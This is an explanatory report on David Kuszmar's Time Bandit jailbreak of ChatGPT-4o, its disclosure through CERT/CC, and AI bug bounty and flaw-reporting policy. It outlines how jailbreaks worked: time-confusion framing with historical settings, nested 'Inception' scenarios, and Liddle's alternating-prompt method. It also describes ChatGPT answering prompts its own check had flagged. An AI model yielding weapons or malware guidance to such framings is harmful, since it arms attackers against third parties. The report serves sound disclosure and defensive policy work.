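# Lessons for AI vulnerability disclosure from David Kuszmar's Time Bandit case

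## How Time Bandit was found, reported and published

Time Bandit is a jailbreak of ChatGPT-4o, OpenAI's chatbot running on its GPT-4o model. David Kuszmar, an independent researcher, found it in November 2024. He spent several weeks looking for someone who would take the report before the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University published a note on the jailbreak on 30 January 2025. The case is relevant to AI vulnerability disclosure because the flaw was in the model's answers, while the established ways of reporting flaws had developed around software and servers.

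### The terms

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions for building weapons, and often put filters around them as well. A jailbreak exploits a model-behavior flaw, which is a fault in what a model says or does. Researchers find such flaws constantly, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, and companies can usually fix one once they learn of it.

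A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security, for example by reaching data they aren't authorized to see. Whether a jailbreak also counts depends on the definition. CERT/CC's guide for people who handle vulnerability reports quotes a definition from NIST, the US standards agency, that includes weaknesses in "internal controls" that an attacker could exploit. A model's safeguards could plausibly count as such controls. OpenAI's policy on cataloguing vulnerabilities uses a narrower definition, limited to threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems and data, and leaves jailbreaks to other channels.

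In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the product's maker (the "vendor") first and publishes after an agreed time, often with the help of a neutral coordinator. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes this negotiated approach from "responsible" disclosure, in which the finder sets the timetable and expects the vendor to keep to it.

A bug bounty is a program in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a published scope. OpenAI (2023) announced its own on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. Bugcrowd, a commercial platform, manages the submissions and payments.

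Since 1988, the coordinator CERT/CC has taken reports of flaws, passed them to the vendors concerned and published notes on them. It receives reports through VINCE, a web platform it describes in *Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE)*. If its staff decide to help with a case, they contact the vendor and start an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes. They help the vendor develop and test a fix if it replies. If it doesn't, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway.

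### From discovery to VINCE

Most of what the public knows about the early weeks comes from a January 2025 report by the security news site BleepingComputer, which Digitpatrox reposted as *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*. Kuszmar told the site that he was doing interpretability research, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs, when he noticed that ChatGPT-4o was confused about time. It could not work out when "now" was unless it ran code to check the clock. This related to a hypothesis he had about awareness in AI systems, so he probed further and came to think that the model would have little defense against an attack that exploited this confusion.

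The model could no longer determine which period it was in, and it then gave instructions on subjects it normally refused to discuss. BleepingComputer reports that the method also relied on ambiguity in how the model interpreted and applied its own rules. Between them, Kuszmar and the site's staff obtained sensitive material on nuclear topics, weapons and malware. Kuszmar also tried the method on Google's Gemini, where it had limited success and yielded much less detail.

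Kuszmar then tried to tell OpenAI but, according to BleepingComputer, could not reach anyone there who would take the report. He was referred to Bugcrowd, though the site does not make clear by whom. He did not file there because he thought the flaw and the information it could expose were too sensitive to give to a third party. He approached the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defense agency, as well as the FBI and other government bodies, but got no help from them. "For weeks, it felt like I was physically being crushed to death," he said.

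In December BleepingComputer tried to contact OpenAI on his behalf and got no response either. The site then referred him to VINCE, and CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. A referral from CISA, which sponsors CERT/CC's vulnerability notes, would have put the report on the same path.

### CERT/CC's test

CERT/CC staff report that they reproduced Kuszmar's jailbreak in note VU#733789, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). It worked through ordinary prompts, without the user logging in, and through ChatGPT's web search feature, which required a login. Historical settings in the 1800s and 1900s gave the best results.

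During the test, ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt, stated that it violated OpenAI's usage policies, and then answered it anyway. CERT/CC saw this several times in a row. Some part of OpenAI's system had evidently recognized the request as forbidden, but that did not stop ChatGPT from answering. CERT/CC does not explain why. One possible reason is that the check on prompts ran separately from the process that produced the reply, in which case better detection alone would not have fixed the problem.

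CERT/CC warned that a motivated attacker could use the jailbreak at scale to produce phishing emails and malware, and that working through a legitimate service would help hide the activity. The note contains no reports of Time Bandit being used in an actual attack.

### The 45 days and the vendor's answer

CERT/CC published its note on 30 January 2025, 45 days after it notified OpenAI. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day interval whether or not the vendor has a fix. The policy counts from the initial report, but CERT/CC's advice to vendors counts from its first attempt to contact them, which puts the note exactly on schedule. The wait was slightly longer counted from Kuszmar's own report, by at most about two weeks, because BleepingComputer didn't send him to VINCE until December.

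CERT/CC's policy allows it to publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the remedy requires changes to standards or to core components of an operating system. It seems to have used neither exception here and kept to its normal schedule, although Kuszmar regarded his finding as an emergency. The policy also lets CERT/CC decline reports at its discretion, so publishing a flaw in model behavior as a vulnerability was a choice. CERT/CC intends to get an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, for every eligible flaw it coordinates, but the Time Bandit note has no CVE number, and CERT/CC gives no reason.

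CERT/CC's note seems contradictory about OpenAI's response. Under "Solution", CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability, and quoted a spokesperson who expressed appreciation for the disclosure and said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust against exploits, including jailbreaks. Further down, CERT/CC listed OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and wrote that it had received no statement from the vendor.

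CERT/CC's guide to the fields of its notes explains most of this. "Unknown" is the default entry, and it can mean that CERT/CC has notified a vendor but has not received or processed a response. A "vendor statement" is an official reply, usually with a cryptographic signature or other proof of origin, that CERT/CC prints almost unedited. CERT/CC's *For Vendors* explains that vendors enter both the status and the statement in VINCE. So most likely, a spokesperson sent CERT/CC a few sentences and nobody at OpenAI completed the formal entry. BleepingComputer received the same sentences with a word or two changed, which suggests they were written for the press.

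Even so, the status is odd, because CERT/CC marks a vendor "Affected" when it has strong evidence, such as first-hand knowledge, and its staff had seen the jailbreak work. The status also doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed anything, because CERT/CC does not change it when a vendor releases a remedy. That leaves CERT/CC's own word "mitigated" as evidence of a fix, since the spokesperson's statement mentions no specific one. When CERT/CC re-released the note on 27 July 2026, it kept the text and added links to BleepingComputer's report and to Kuszmar's article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026). By then the formal process had gone better at least once. CERT/CC's April 2025 note on a later jailbreak from Kuszmar, which affected several companies' models, included statements from various vendors.

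### Whether the flaw still worked at publication

BleepingComputer tested Time Bandit again around the time the note appeared and found that it still worked, with only some mitigations in place. Sources differ slightly on the date. The reposted text says the test happened "yesterday", while SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*, which relies on BleepingComputer, says it happened on Thursday morning, the day CERT/CC published.

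The only mitigation BleepingComputer names is deleting prompts that tried to exploit the flaw. CERT/CC had already seen this in its own test, where ChatGPT deleted the prompt but answered it anyway. BleepingComputer acknowledged that it might not know of every change OpenAI had made. It also learned that OpenAI was still working on improvements against this and other jailbreaks and could not commit to a date for a full fix. The flaw was therefore "mitigated" only in a weak sense, since OpenAI had changed something but users could still get the forbidden answers. Publishing at that point did not break CERT/CC's rules, because the 45 days run out whether or not there is a fix.

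The German technology site Heise reported in *ChatGPT* that the flaw was still usable after OpenAI's reply with a few small tricks, which it did not specify. BleepingComputer mentions incomplete mitigations but no such tricks, and Heise cites no other source for the claim.

### No channel, or a channel the finder will not use

Press accounts of the case tend to merge two different failures. Heise wrote that neither OpenAI nor the US authorities listened to Kuszmar and that OpenAI apparently ignored the problem for a long time. It mentions the referral to Bugcrowd but not why he didn't follow it up. SC Media omits the referral and mentions only unsuccessful attempts to contact OpenAI directly. A reader of either account would conclude that Kuszmar had nowhere to report the problem.

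According to BleepingComputer's fuller account, Kuszmar had a channel for reporting the flaw but would not use it. A company with no channel has to open one and staff it, whereas a company whose channel finders avoid has to change its terms, such as who reads a report, how they protect it, and what the finder may say afterwards.

OpenAI officially had a channel for reporting jailbreaks. When its bug bounty opened in 2023, the rules excluded jailbreaks but directed people to a separate form for model-safety issues, as TechTarget reported in *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. An OpenAI security contact file with an expiry date in January 2024 also lists an email address for disclosures, and an April 2025 copy of a later file lists Bugcrowd first, then the same address. BleepingComputer does not report whether Kuszmar tried the form or the address. If he used the form, getting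 no reply would not have been unusual. In *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that people who send in a thorough report will probably hear nothing back, and asked for at least a standard reply.

The Bugcrowd route would probably have failed even if Kuszmar had set aside his objection. In September 2024, two months before Kuszmar's discovery, a hacker known as Amadon submitted a different ChatGPT jailbreak to OpenAI's bounty program. Paganini reported in *Hacker tricked ChatGPT into providing detailed instructions to make a homemade bomb* that Amadon was told the problem concerned model safety and did not meet the program's criteria, and that Bugcrowd invited Amadon to report it through a different channel. The referral therefore sent Kuszmar to a program that he considered unsafe for the material and whose rules excluded it.

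Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw a similar distinction for the industry as a whole, without mentioning Kuszmar. They write that many vendors offer no official way to report a jailbreak, and that most existing programs demand nondisclosure agreements so broad that some capable researchers may already be staying away. Kuszmar objected because he worried about who would see the material, whereas the researchers they describe worry about being silenced.

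His objection is also hard to reconcile with his later use of VINCE, CERT/CC's reporting platform. CERT/CC is also a third party, and its policy allows it to share details with vendors, outside experts and its sponsors before publication. BleepingComputer does not explain why he accepted VINCE but not Bugcrowd. He may have trusted a government-backed university coordinator more than a commercial platform, or he may have run out of alternatives by December.

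Kuszmar is the only source for how and when he found the flaw, his attempts to reach OpenAI, the referral and his reason for refusing it, and the approaches to CISA, the FBI and other agencies. Heise and SC Media took these points from BleepingComputer, so their reports don't independently confirm them. BleepingComputer can confirm that it contacted OpenAI in December without getting a reply and that it sent Kuszmar to VINCE. CERT/CC can confirm its own test and the dates of notification and publication. OpenAI's failure to answer BleepingComputer makes Kuszmar's account of silence more believable, although a journalist's inquiry and a researcher's flaw report may well go to different people. OpenAI's public statement thanked him for disclosing his findings but did not address how long it had taken him to reach the company.

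## The case for keeping jailbreaks out of bug bounties

OpenAI left jailbreaks out of its bug bounty from the start. BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* reproduces the program's April 2023 rules at length. OpenAI's stated reason was that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that dealing with them often takes substantial research and a broader approach. The company would not pay for jailbreaks such as "DAN", a popular prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character without rules, or for getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things or write malicious code.

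The one exception was a prompt or answer that also had a security impact on a covered service, provided OpenAI could verify that impact directly. A researcher could therefore earn a reward for a prompt that exposed another customer's data, but not for one that only made ChatGPT describe a bomb.

### Why jailbreaks fit a bounty badly

A jailbreak usually does not breach anyone's account or data. The user types a request in their own session and reads the answer there. Any harm comes later and depends on what the user does with the answer. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* applies this reasoning to the company's AI assistant and does not normally pay for prompt attacks that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker.

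OpenAI's own argument was that jailbreaks are harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. When a researcher reports a flaw in ordinary software, an engineer can usually find the faulty code, change it and check that the attack no longer works. A model's refusals come mostly from training, so there is no single line to correct. The developer can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, but either step may leave a close variant of the jailbreak working or make the model refuse harmless requests. Time Bandit, for example, still worked after OpenAI's first mitigations.

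Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful about fixes than OpenAI, but the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Blocking a particular method is often feasible, but OpenAI was talking about the underlying weakness, which the next method will exploit.

Jailbreak reports would also be hard to sort. Bounties normally pay only for flaws the company doesn't already know about, so staff have to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. If one person gets forbidden answers from ChatGPT by setting the conversation in 1850 and another does it with 1920, they have arguably found one flaw, but each could make a case for payment. Rewording a prompt also takes no technical skill. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or about a dozen a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A jailbreak bounty open to everyone who uses ChatGPT could easily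 draw many times that number of reports, most of them variants. OpenAI's 2023 rules do not include this argument, but Anthropic (2025) gave a related one, saying it limited one of its programs to invited researchers so that it could respond to submissions with timely feedback.

The companies also point out that much of what a jailbreak yields can be found with a web search. In its criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) ruled out harmful answers that are already available online. OpenAI's current rules exclude jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. This is the weakest part of the case, because it justifies excluding only jailbreaks that yield little. It also leaves out the help a model gives by collecting and explaining scattered material. Microsoft's classification of AI flaws accounts for that help by covering content that greatly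 reduces the effort or expertise a harmful activity requires, particularly when the model synthesizes information that is not widely available.

### Where Bugcrowd sent Amadon

The jailbreak that the hacker Amadon reported in September 2024 was serious. Amadon first asked ChatGPT for instructions for a fertilizer bomb like the one used in Oklahoma City in 1995, and it refused. He then presented the request as part of a fictional game, and as he refined his prompts, the chatbot gave increasingly specific instructions for minefields and explosives. Paganini reports that the news site TechCrunch showed the output to an explosives expert, who confirmed that someone could use it to make a bomb. TechCrunch considered the instructions too sensitive to publish.

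None of this affected the outcome at Bugcrowd, because the rules were based on the type of flaw, regardless of how dangerous the answer was. Paganini does not name the "different channel" that Bugcrowd suggested to Amadon. It was most likely OpenAI's form for model-safety reports, since under the 2023 rules finders had to use "the appropriate form" and could not report such issues through Bugcrowd.

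Kuszmar was referred to Bugcrowd a few months later and would probably have ended up at the same form. The form might have suited him better than a third party's platform, because OpenAI described it as a way to get reports to its own researchers.

### The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that pose real risks but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Most of the problems OpenAI (2026) lists involve agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, such as by browsing websites. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in text it will read, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI pays for reports of prompt injections that make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information, if they work at least 50% of the time. It also accepts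 reports of agents taking forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and of other agent behavior that could plausibly cause material harm.

The rest of the list covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including how its models reason, and ways to get around its account controls, such as evading a ban. These problems have little to do with harmful answers.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% rule far too high a burden, since an attack that works only once can still do great damage. That is true, but a company also needs to reproduce an attack to tell whether a fix has stopped it, which takes a lot of testing when the flaw appears one time in fifty. The rule may be looser in practice than in the announcement. The same post quotes the program's detailed rules as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits"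 with a high impact, if the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

The top reward is $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear steps for fixing them, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Actual payments have been much smaller. DIGIT found two rewards in the first few days, averaging $500, not far below the security program's recent average of $590.95. When the forum post appeared later in the year, the total had reached six rewards and the recent average was $250, the minimum. OpenAI has since raised its security bounties steeply, to as much as $172,000 with bonuses for an exceptional critical flaw, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

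Jailbreaks remain out of scope for OpenAI's bug bounty, and the reasoning has hardly changed since 2023. The forum post quotes OpenAI's rules, which call disallowed content "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as saying that the program rewards bug fixes and cannot reward requests for general product improvements.

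OpenAI allows two exceptions. It runs private campaigns on certain types of harm, such as biological risk, and researchers can apply to join them. It may also reward a flaw outside the listed categories, case by case, if the flaw creates a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

### Whether Time Bandit would qualify today

If a researcher found the same flaw in a current OpenAI product, the program would reject it by default because it is a jailbreak. The 50% rule for agent hijacking would not apply, because the user attacks nobody else's agent. The program's general requirement of consistent reproduction would be easier to meet, since CERT/CC got the jailbreak to work several times in a row.

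The finder would then have to rely on the case-by-case exception. Whether Time Bandit opens a direct path to "user harm" depends on how OpenAI interprets the phrase. The people most at risk from weapons instructions or malware are the user's potential victims, who may never have used ChatGPT. A broad interpretation would include these victims. The sensitivity of the material would also help the finder's case, unless OpenAI decided that the same material could be found with a search engine.

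The remediation condition is harder to meet, because "make the model less confused about time" sounds like the general improvement that OpenAI says it cannot reward. In CERT/CC's test, ChatGPT answered prompts it had just removed. A finder could instead report this as a design fault with an obvious remedy, which is to withhold the answer when the check flags a prompt. According to SecurityWeek, the rules cover design and implementation issues that let people bypass protections against abuse. A report framed this way would have a fair chance, but it would cover only the failed check and leave the confusion about time in place.

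The private campaigns would probably not help, because they test for jailbreaks on biological risk, while the published accounts of Time Bandit mention nuclear topics, weapons and malware. So a reward would depend on OpenAI's discretion, and the finder would still have to file through Bugcrowd, which Kuszmar refused to do.

### Google and Microsoft

Google has a similar policy. It launched a dedicated reward program for AI flaws in October 2025, after its staff admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports. The program excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward program is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". The top reward, $20,000, is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship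 product.

Google's program covers some prompt injection, although SecurityWeek also lists it among the exclusions. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, names data theft through prompt injection as one of the problems the program is meant to address. Google evidently cares about the effect on another user's security, whatever technique the attacker used.

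Microsoft pays between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in Copilot but excludes what it calls content-related issues. It rates security flaws by severity but marks content issues only as in or out of scope for investigation. Instructions for nuclear or biological weapons are in scope if the information is not readily available to the public. Microsoft could therefore investigate a finding like Time Bandit but normally would not pay a bounty for it. Microsoft also asks people to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so OpenAI's rules may apply to someone who jailbreaks Copilot.

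### Paid searches for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been paying for jailbreaks since 2024. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of harmful behavior. The forum post lists programs with rewards of up to $15,000 in August 2024, up to $25,000 in May 2025 and up to $35,000 later. In the May 2025 program, invited researchers attacked a new version of Anthropic's safety classifiers before its release. These classifiers are separate AI systems that block harmful requests and answers, and the researchers had to get past them on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

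This design deals with most of the objections to paying for jailbreaks. Anthropic limits the number of reports by choosing who takes part. Its later program also set the harmful questions in advance and judged jailbreaks by whether they got those questions answered, which leaves less room to argue about whether a finding matters. Testing a classifier also makes flaws easier to fix, because a company can update the classifier without retraining the main model.

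OpenAI has adopted a similar design for biological risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions answered from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI (2026) made the biological program permanent in July 2026 and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, which exceeds the current $30,000 maximum base reward for most critical flaws in ChatGPT.

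The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, accepted a wider range of findings. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty the institute ran on its language model OLMo in August 2024, in which 495 hackers took part. A panel paid participants who showed that the institute needed to tell the public more about the model's intended uses, capabilities and hazards. The remedy was a change to the model's documentation, so a finding could earn money even if nobody knew how to remove the flaw by retraining.

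These programs show that companies don't have to exclude jailbreaks, but not that a company could pay for every one. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their programs manageable by limiting the subject matter and who could take part. OpenAI's biological program and Anthropic's latest one also required participants to sign nondisclosure agreements. Someone who comes across a jailbreak by accident, as Kuszmar did, is unlikely to have joined such a program beforehand.

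### Receiving reports without paying for them

The main objection to the companies' case is that it only justifies refusing to pay for jailbreak reports. Without payments, staff don't have to settle who found a flaw first or what it is worth, and people have less reason to send fifty versions of the same prompt. Someone still has to read the reports, but if a flaw takes months of research to fix, the developer should, if anything, hear about it early.

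The companies accept this in principle. Google asks users to report jailbreaks through the feedback function in its products, which records the model and the context. Microsoft takes content reports through the same portal as security reports, under the heading "AI derived harm". In May 2025 Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on public platforms. According to the forum post, Anthropic's form offered no money, but the company promised to contact people within seven days if the jailbreak worked.

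OpenAI's offer in 2023 was vaguer. Its rules said the form would allow researchers to use the reports to improve the model, but did not promise a reply, a deadline or credit for the finder. This is consistent with the later complaint on OpenAI's forum about unanswered reports. The March 2026 announcement does not mention the form. It invites people interested in jailbreaks to apply for a private campaign when one opens, but does not say where to report a jailbreak they have already found.

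## The case for a disclosure system that covers model behavior

Kuszmar wants changes beyond a better way to report jailbreaks. His July 2026 article for IEEE Spectrum describes exploits that worked on nearly all the major language models, which he regards as a security problem for the whole industry. According to the article's published summary, he calls for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale research into the models' safety before society integrates them further.

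None of this is a plan for handling flaw reports. Such a plan would help with transparency by showing outsiders which flaws exist and how long companies take to fix them. But the researchers who have designed disclosure systems ask for less than Kuszmar does. Their proposals let companies release models at their own pace, and are meant to get flaw reports to someone who can act on them.

### One jailbreak, eight chatbots

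The best argument for a neutral coordinator comes from Kuszmar's next jailbreak, "Inception". The user asks a model to imagine a scenario, then a second one inside it. With further prompting in the second scenario, the model answers as though it had no safeguards. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits Inception to Kuszmar, whose name it misspells, and a separate jailbreak to Jacob Liddle. In Liddle's method, the user asks the model how it should not reply to a request, then alternates between ordinary prompts and forbidden ones.

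Inception worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's model. Liddle's jailbreak worked on all of these except Meta AI. Nearly identical wording worked on each service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. Someone who reported Inception only to OpenAI would have left the other seven services exposed, unless OpenAI passed the report on.

AI companies seem unlikely to share vulnerability reports with each other by default. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The person who finds a flaw may not be free to share it either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the nondisclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties don't clearly allow a participant to report the same jailbreak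 to a second company.

CERT/CC contacted several companies, but on different dates. It notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, for its chatbot Grok, on 8 April. When CERT/CC published its note on 25 April, OpenAI had had 50 days' notice and X only 17. The note lists Copilot as affected but has no vendor entry for Microsoft.

CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had supplied statements and changed their services, but its note includes only one formal statement, from DeepSeek, which called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the Inception jailbreak, even though CERT/CC names it among the services on which the jailbreak worked. A coordinator can thus make sure a company hears about a jailbreak, but the company can still answer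 that a jailbreak doesn't count as a vulnerability.

### From vulnerabilities to flaws

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, try to remove that answer by changing the category to "flaw", which they define as any unexpected model behavior outside the "intent and scope" of the model's design. The intent is what the maker says the system is for and how well it should perform. The scope sets the system's limits, including known problems that the maker can't or won't fix within a year. The maker would publish both in an extended version of the model card, the standard document that describes a model and its intended uses.

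Under this definition, a jailbreak is a flaw if it makes the product behave differently from how its maker said it would, whether or not it counts as a security vulnerability. If OpenAI's card stated that ChatGPT refuses to explain how to build weapons, Time Bandit would be a flaw. The card would also have to cover the whole system, including any filters around the model. ChatGPT deleted CERT/CC's prompt but still answered it, which would count as a failure whichever component caused it.

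Cattell and colleagues don't think companies can apply software disclosure rules unchanged, because everyone expects AI models to make some mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, a report that it missed one email is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way to get past it is valuable. Most jailbreak reports are of the second kind, although the finder may need many samples to show that the method works reliably.

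The obvious weakness is that the company writes the card. One of the paper's examples of an acceptable scope statement is that a model has no protections and prompt injections are therefore out of scope. OpenAI could exclude jailbreaks from its card, as it does from its bounty. It would then have to tell customers that it doesn't promise its safeguards will hold, and the embarrassment might deter it. The FLARE-AI team avoids the problem with a broader definition that includes violations of an "implicit policy" on safety or security. Its form accepts every kind of flaw, as Longpre and others had argued for in 2025.

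### What goes into a flaw report

FLARE-AI is an open-source web form for flaw reports. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two members of the group work at CERT.

Many of the researchers interviewed did not know which reporting channels existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic, so Kuszmar's weeks of searching look fairly ordinary. The reporting forms also vary widely. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven fields, while the one for ATLAS, the US nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

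Longpre and colleagues begin their form with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a finder can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

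Developers told the team that they need to know which model and version a person used, how they accessed it and where they were. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name. The other details would have been useful for Time Bandit, which worked in more than one part of ChatGPT.

The template in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* is simpler. The finder describes the flaw, says whether it is a one-off or systematic error, explains how it contradicts the model card, and attaches at least one sample prompt with the answer it produced.

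### Who receives it

A finder can download the FLARE-AI report and send it personally, or have the system send it to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. The report is machine-readable. If the finder names a particular model, FLARE-AI adds the relevant developer, security teams and coordinators to the distribution list. One submission can therefore replace the separate forms Kuszmar would otherwise have had to fill out. The system doesn't store reports.

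The finder still has to know, or guess, which models share the flaw. A coordinator that tests the jailbreak on other products, as CERT/CC seems to have done with Inception, can find affected companies that the finder missed.

Reports that reach a developer may also go unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak to the address that xAI, Grok's developer, gives for such reports. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but the only response was automated.

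Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent clearinghouse as well as a better form. The clearinghouse would accept reports all year, grade them against a common standard and notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give the companies a reasonable time to produce a fix. The finder could then publish and receive credit and a bounty funded by the companies. FLARE-AI, which came out in July 2026, can send reports into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early step that depends on companies choosing to take part.

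Cattell and colleagues focus on what happens when a company rejects a report. The company would first check that the samples support the report, then decide whether the behavior violates the model card. If the company rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data the company didn't want to show the finder. In ordinary software disclosure, they write, the finder's only recourse after a rejection is to go public.

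They planned to test the process, including the panel, at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, in the same event as the OLMo bounty. The organizers' later essay *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* lists the difficulty of identifying reportable problems as one of the major issues they had to address beforehand. A test on an open model whose maker had volunteered is weak evidence of how a commercial developer would treat a ruling it disliked.

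### The British proposals

Two UK government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute, have considered what a company should do when it receives a report of a flaw. *From bugs to bypasses*, which the institute published with the NCSC in September 2025, explores how cybersecurity methods could help with attacks that get around a model's safeguards. According to Professional Security, the institute drew on its experience judging a public contest in attacking AI agents, and the two bodies suggested practices for both bounties and disclosure programs.

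Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes their advice. A company should define the scope clearly, find and address its own weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that a disclosure program doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left open how public a program should be and how companies should work together on attacks that transfer between models, the problem Inception exposed.

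These were suggestions and research questions, so they placed no duty on companies. In February 2026 HackerOne was still urging the British government, in its *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information*, to support formal disclosure mechanisms and strong protections for researchers. HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, has a commercial interest in such mechanisms.

### Protecting the finder

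Anyone who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb is probably breaking its terms of service, even if they intend to report the result. The company could close their account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who found that its image generator plagiarized existing work.

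The paper proposes that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbor would commit a company not to sue good-faith researchers under US laws against computer intrusion or circumventing copyright protections. A technical safe harbor would commit it to make reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts, and to offer an appeal when it did. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

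The most important condition in Longpre and colleagues' proposal is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw the protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked. Even a generous promise would cover only the company's own civil claims, because a company cannot guarantee that prosecutors won't bring charges.

Companies have adopted parts of this. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety, though the authors found the wording ambiguous. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

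In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard text called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organizations that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action, exempt researchers from some restrictive terms of service, and support them if a third party makes a claim against them. The promise covers only systems the organization owns or controls, so a researcher testing Inception on eight services would need a promise from every company involved.

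Adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne's announcement names no adopters. Companies that take part can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment and got no reply before publication. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

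The published reports on Time Bandit mention no lawsuit or suspended account, so a safe harbor would probably not have brought Kuszmar an answer any sooner. It would mainly help people who never report a flaw because they fear the consequences. The outside assessors that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in late 2026 work by invitation, so their access doesn't help people who find flaws without being invited.

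### A Time Bandit report under the proposed system

If all these proposals were in force, a researcher who found a flaw like Time Bandit would know within hours where to report it. FLARE-AI's information page lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each, whereas Kuszmar learned of VINCE only through journalists.

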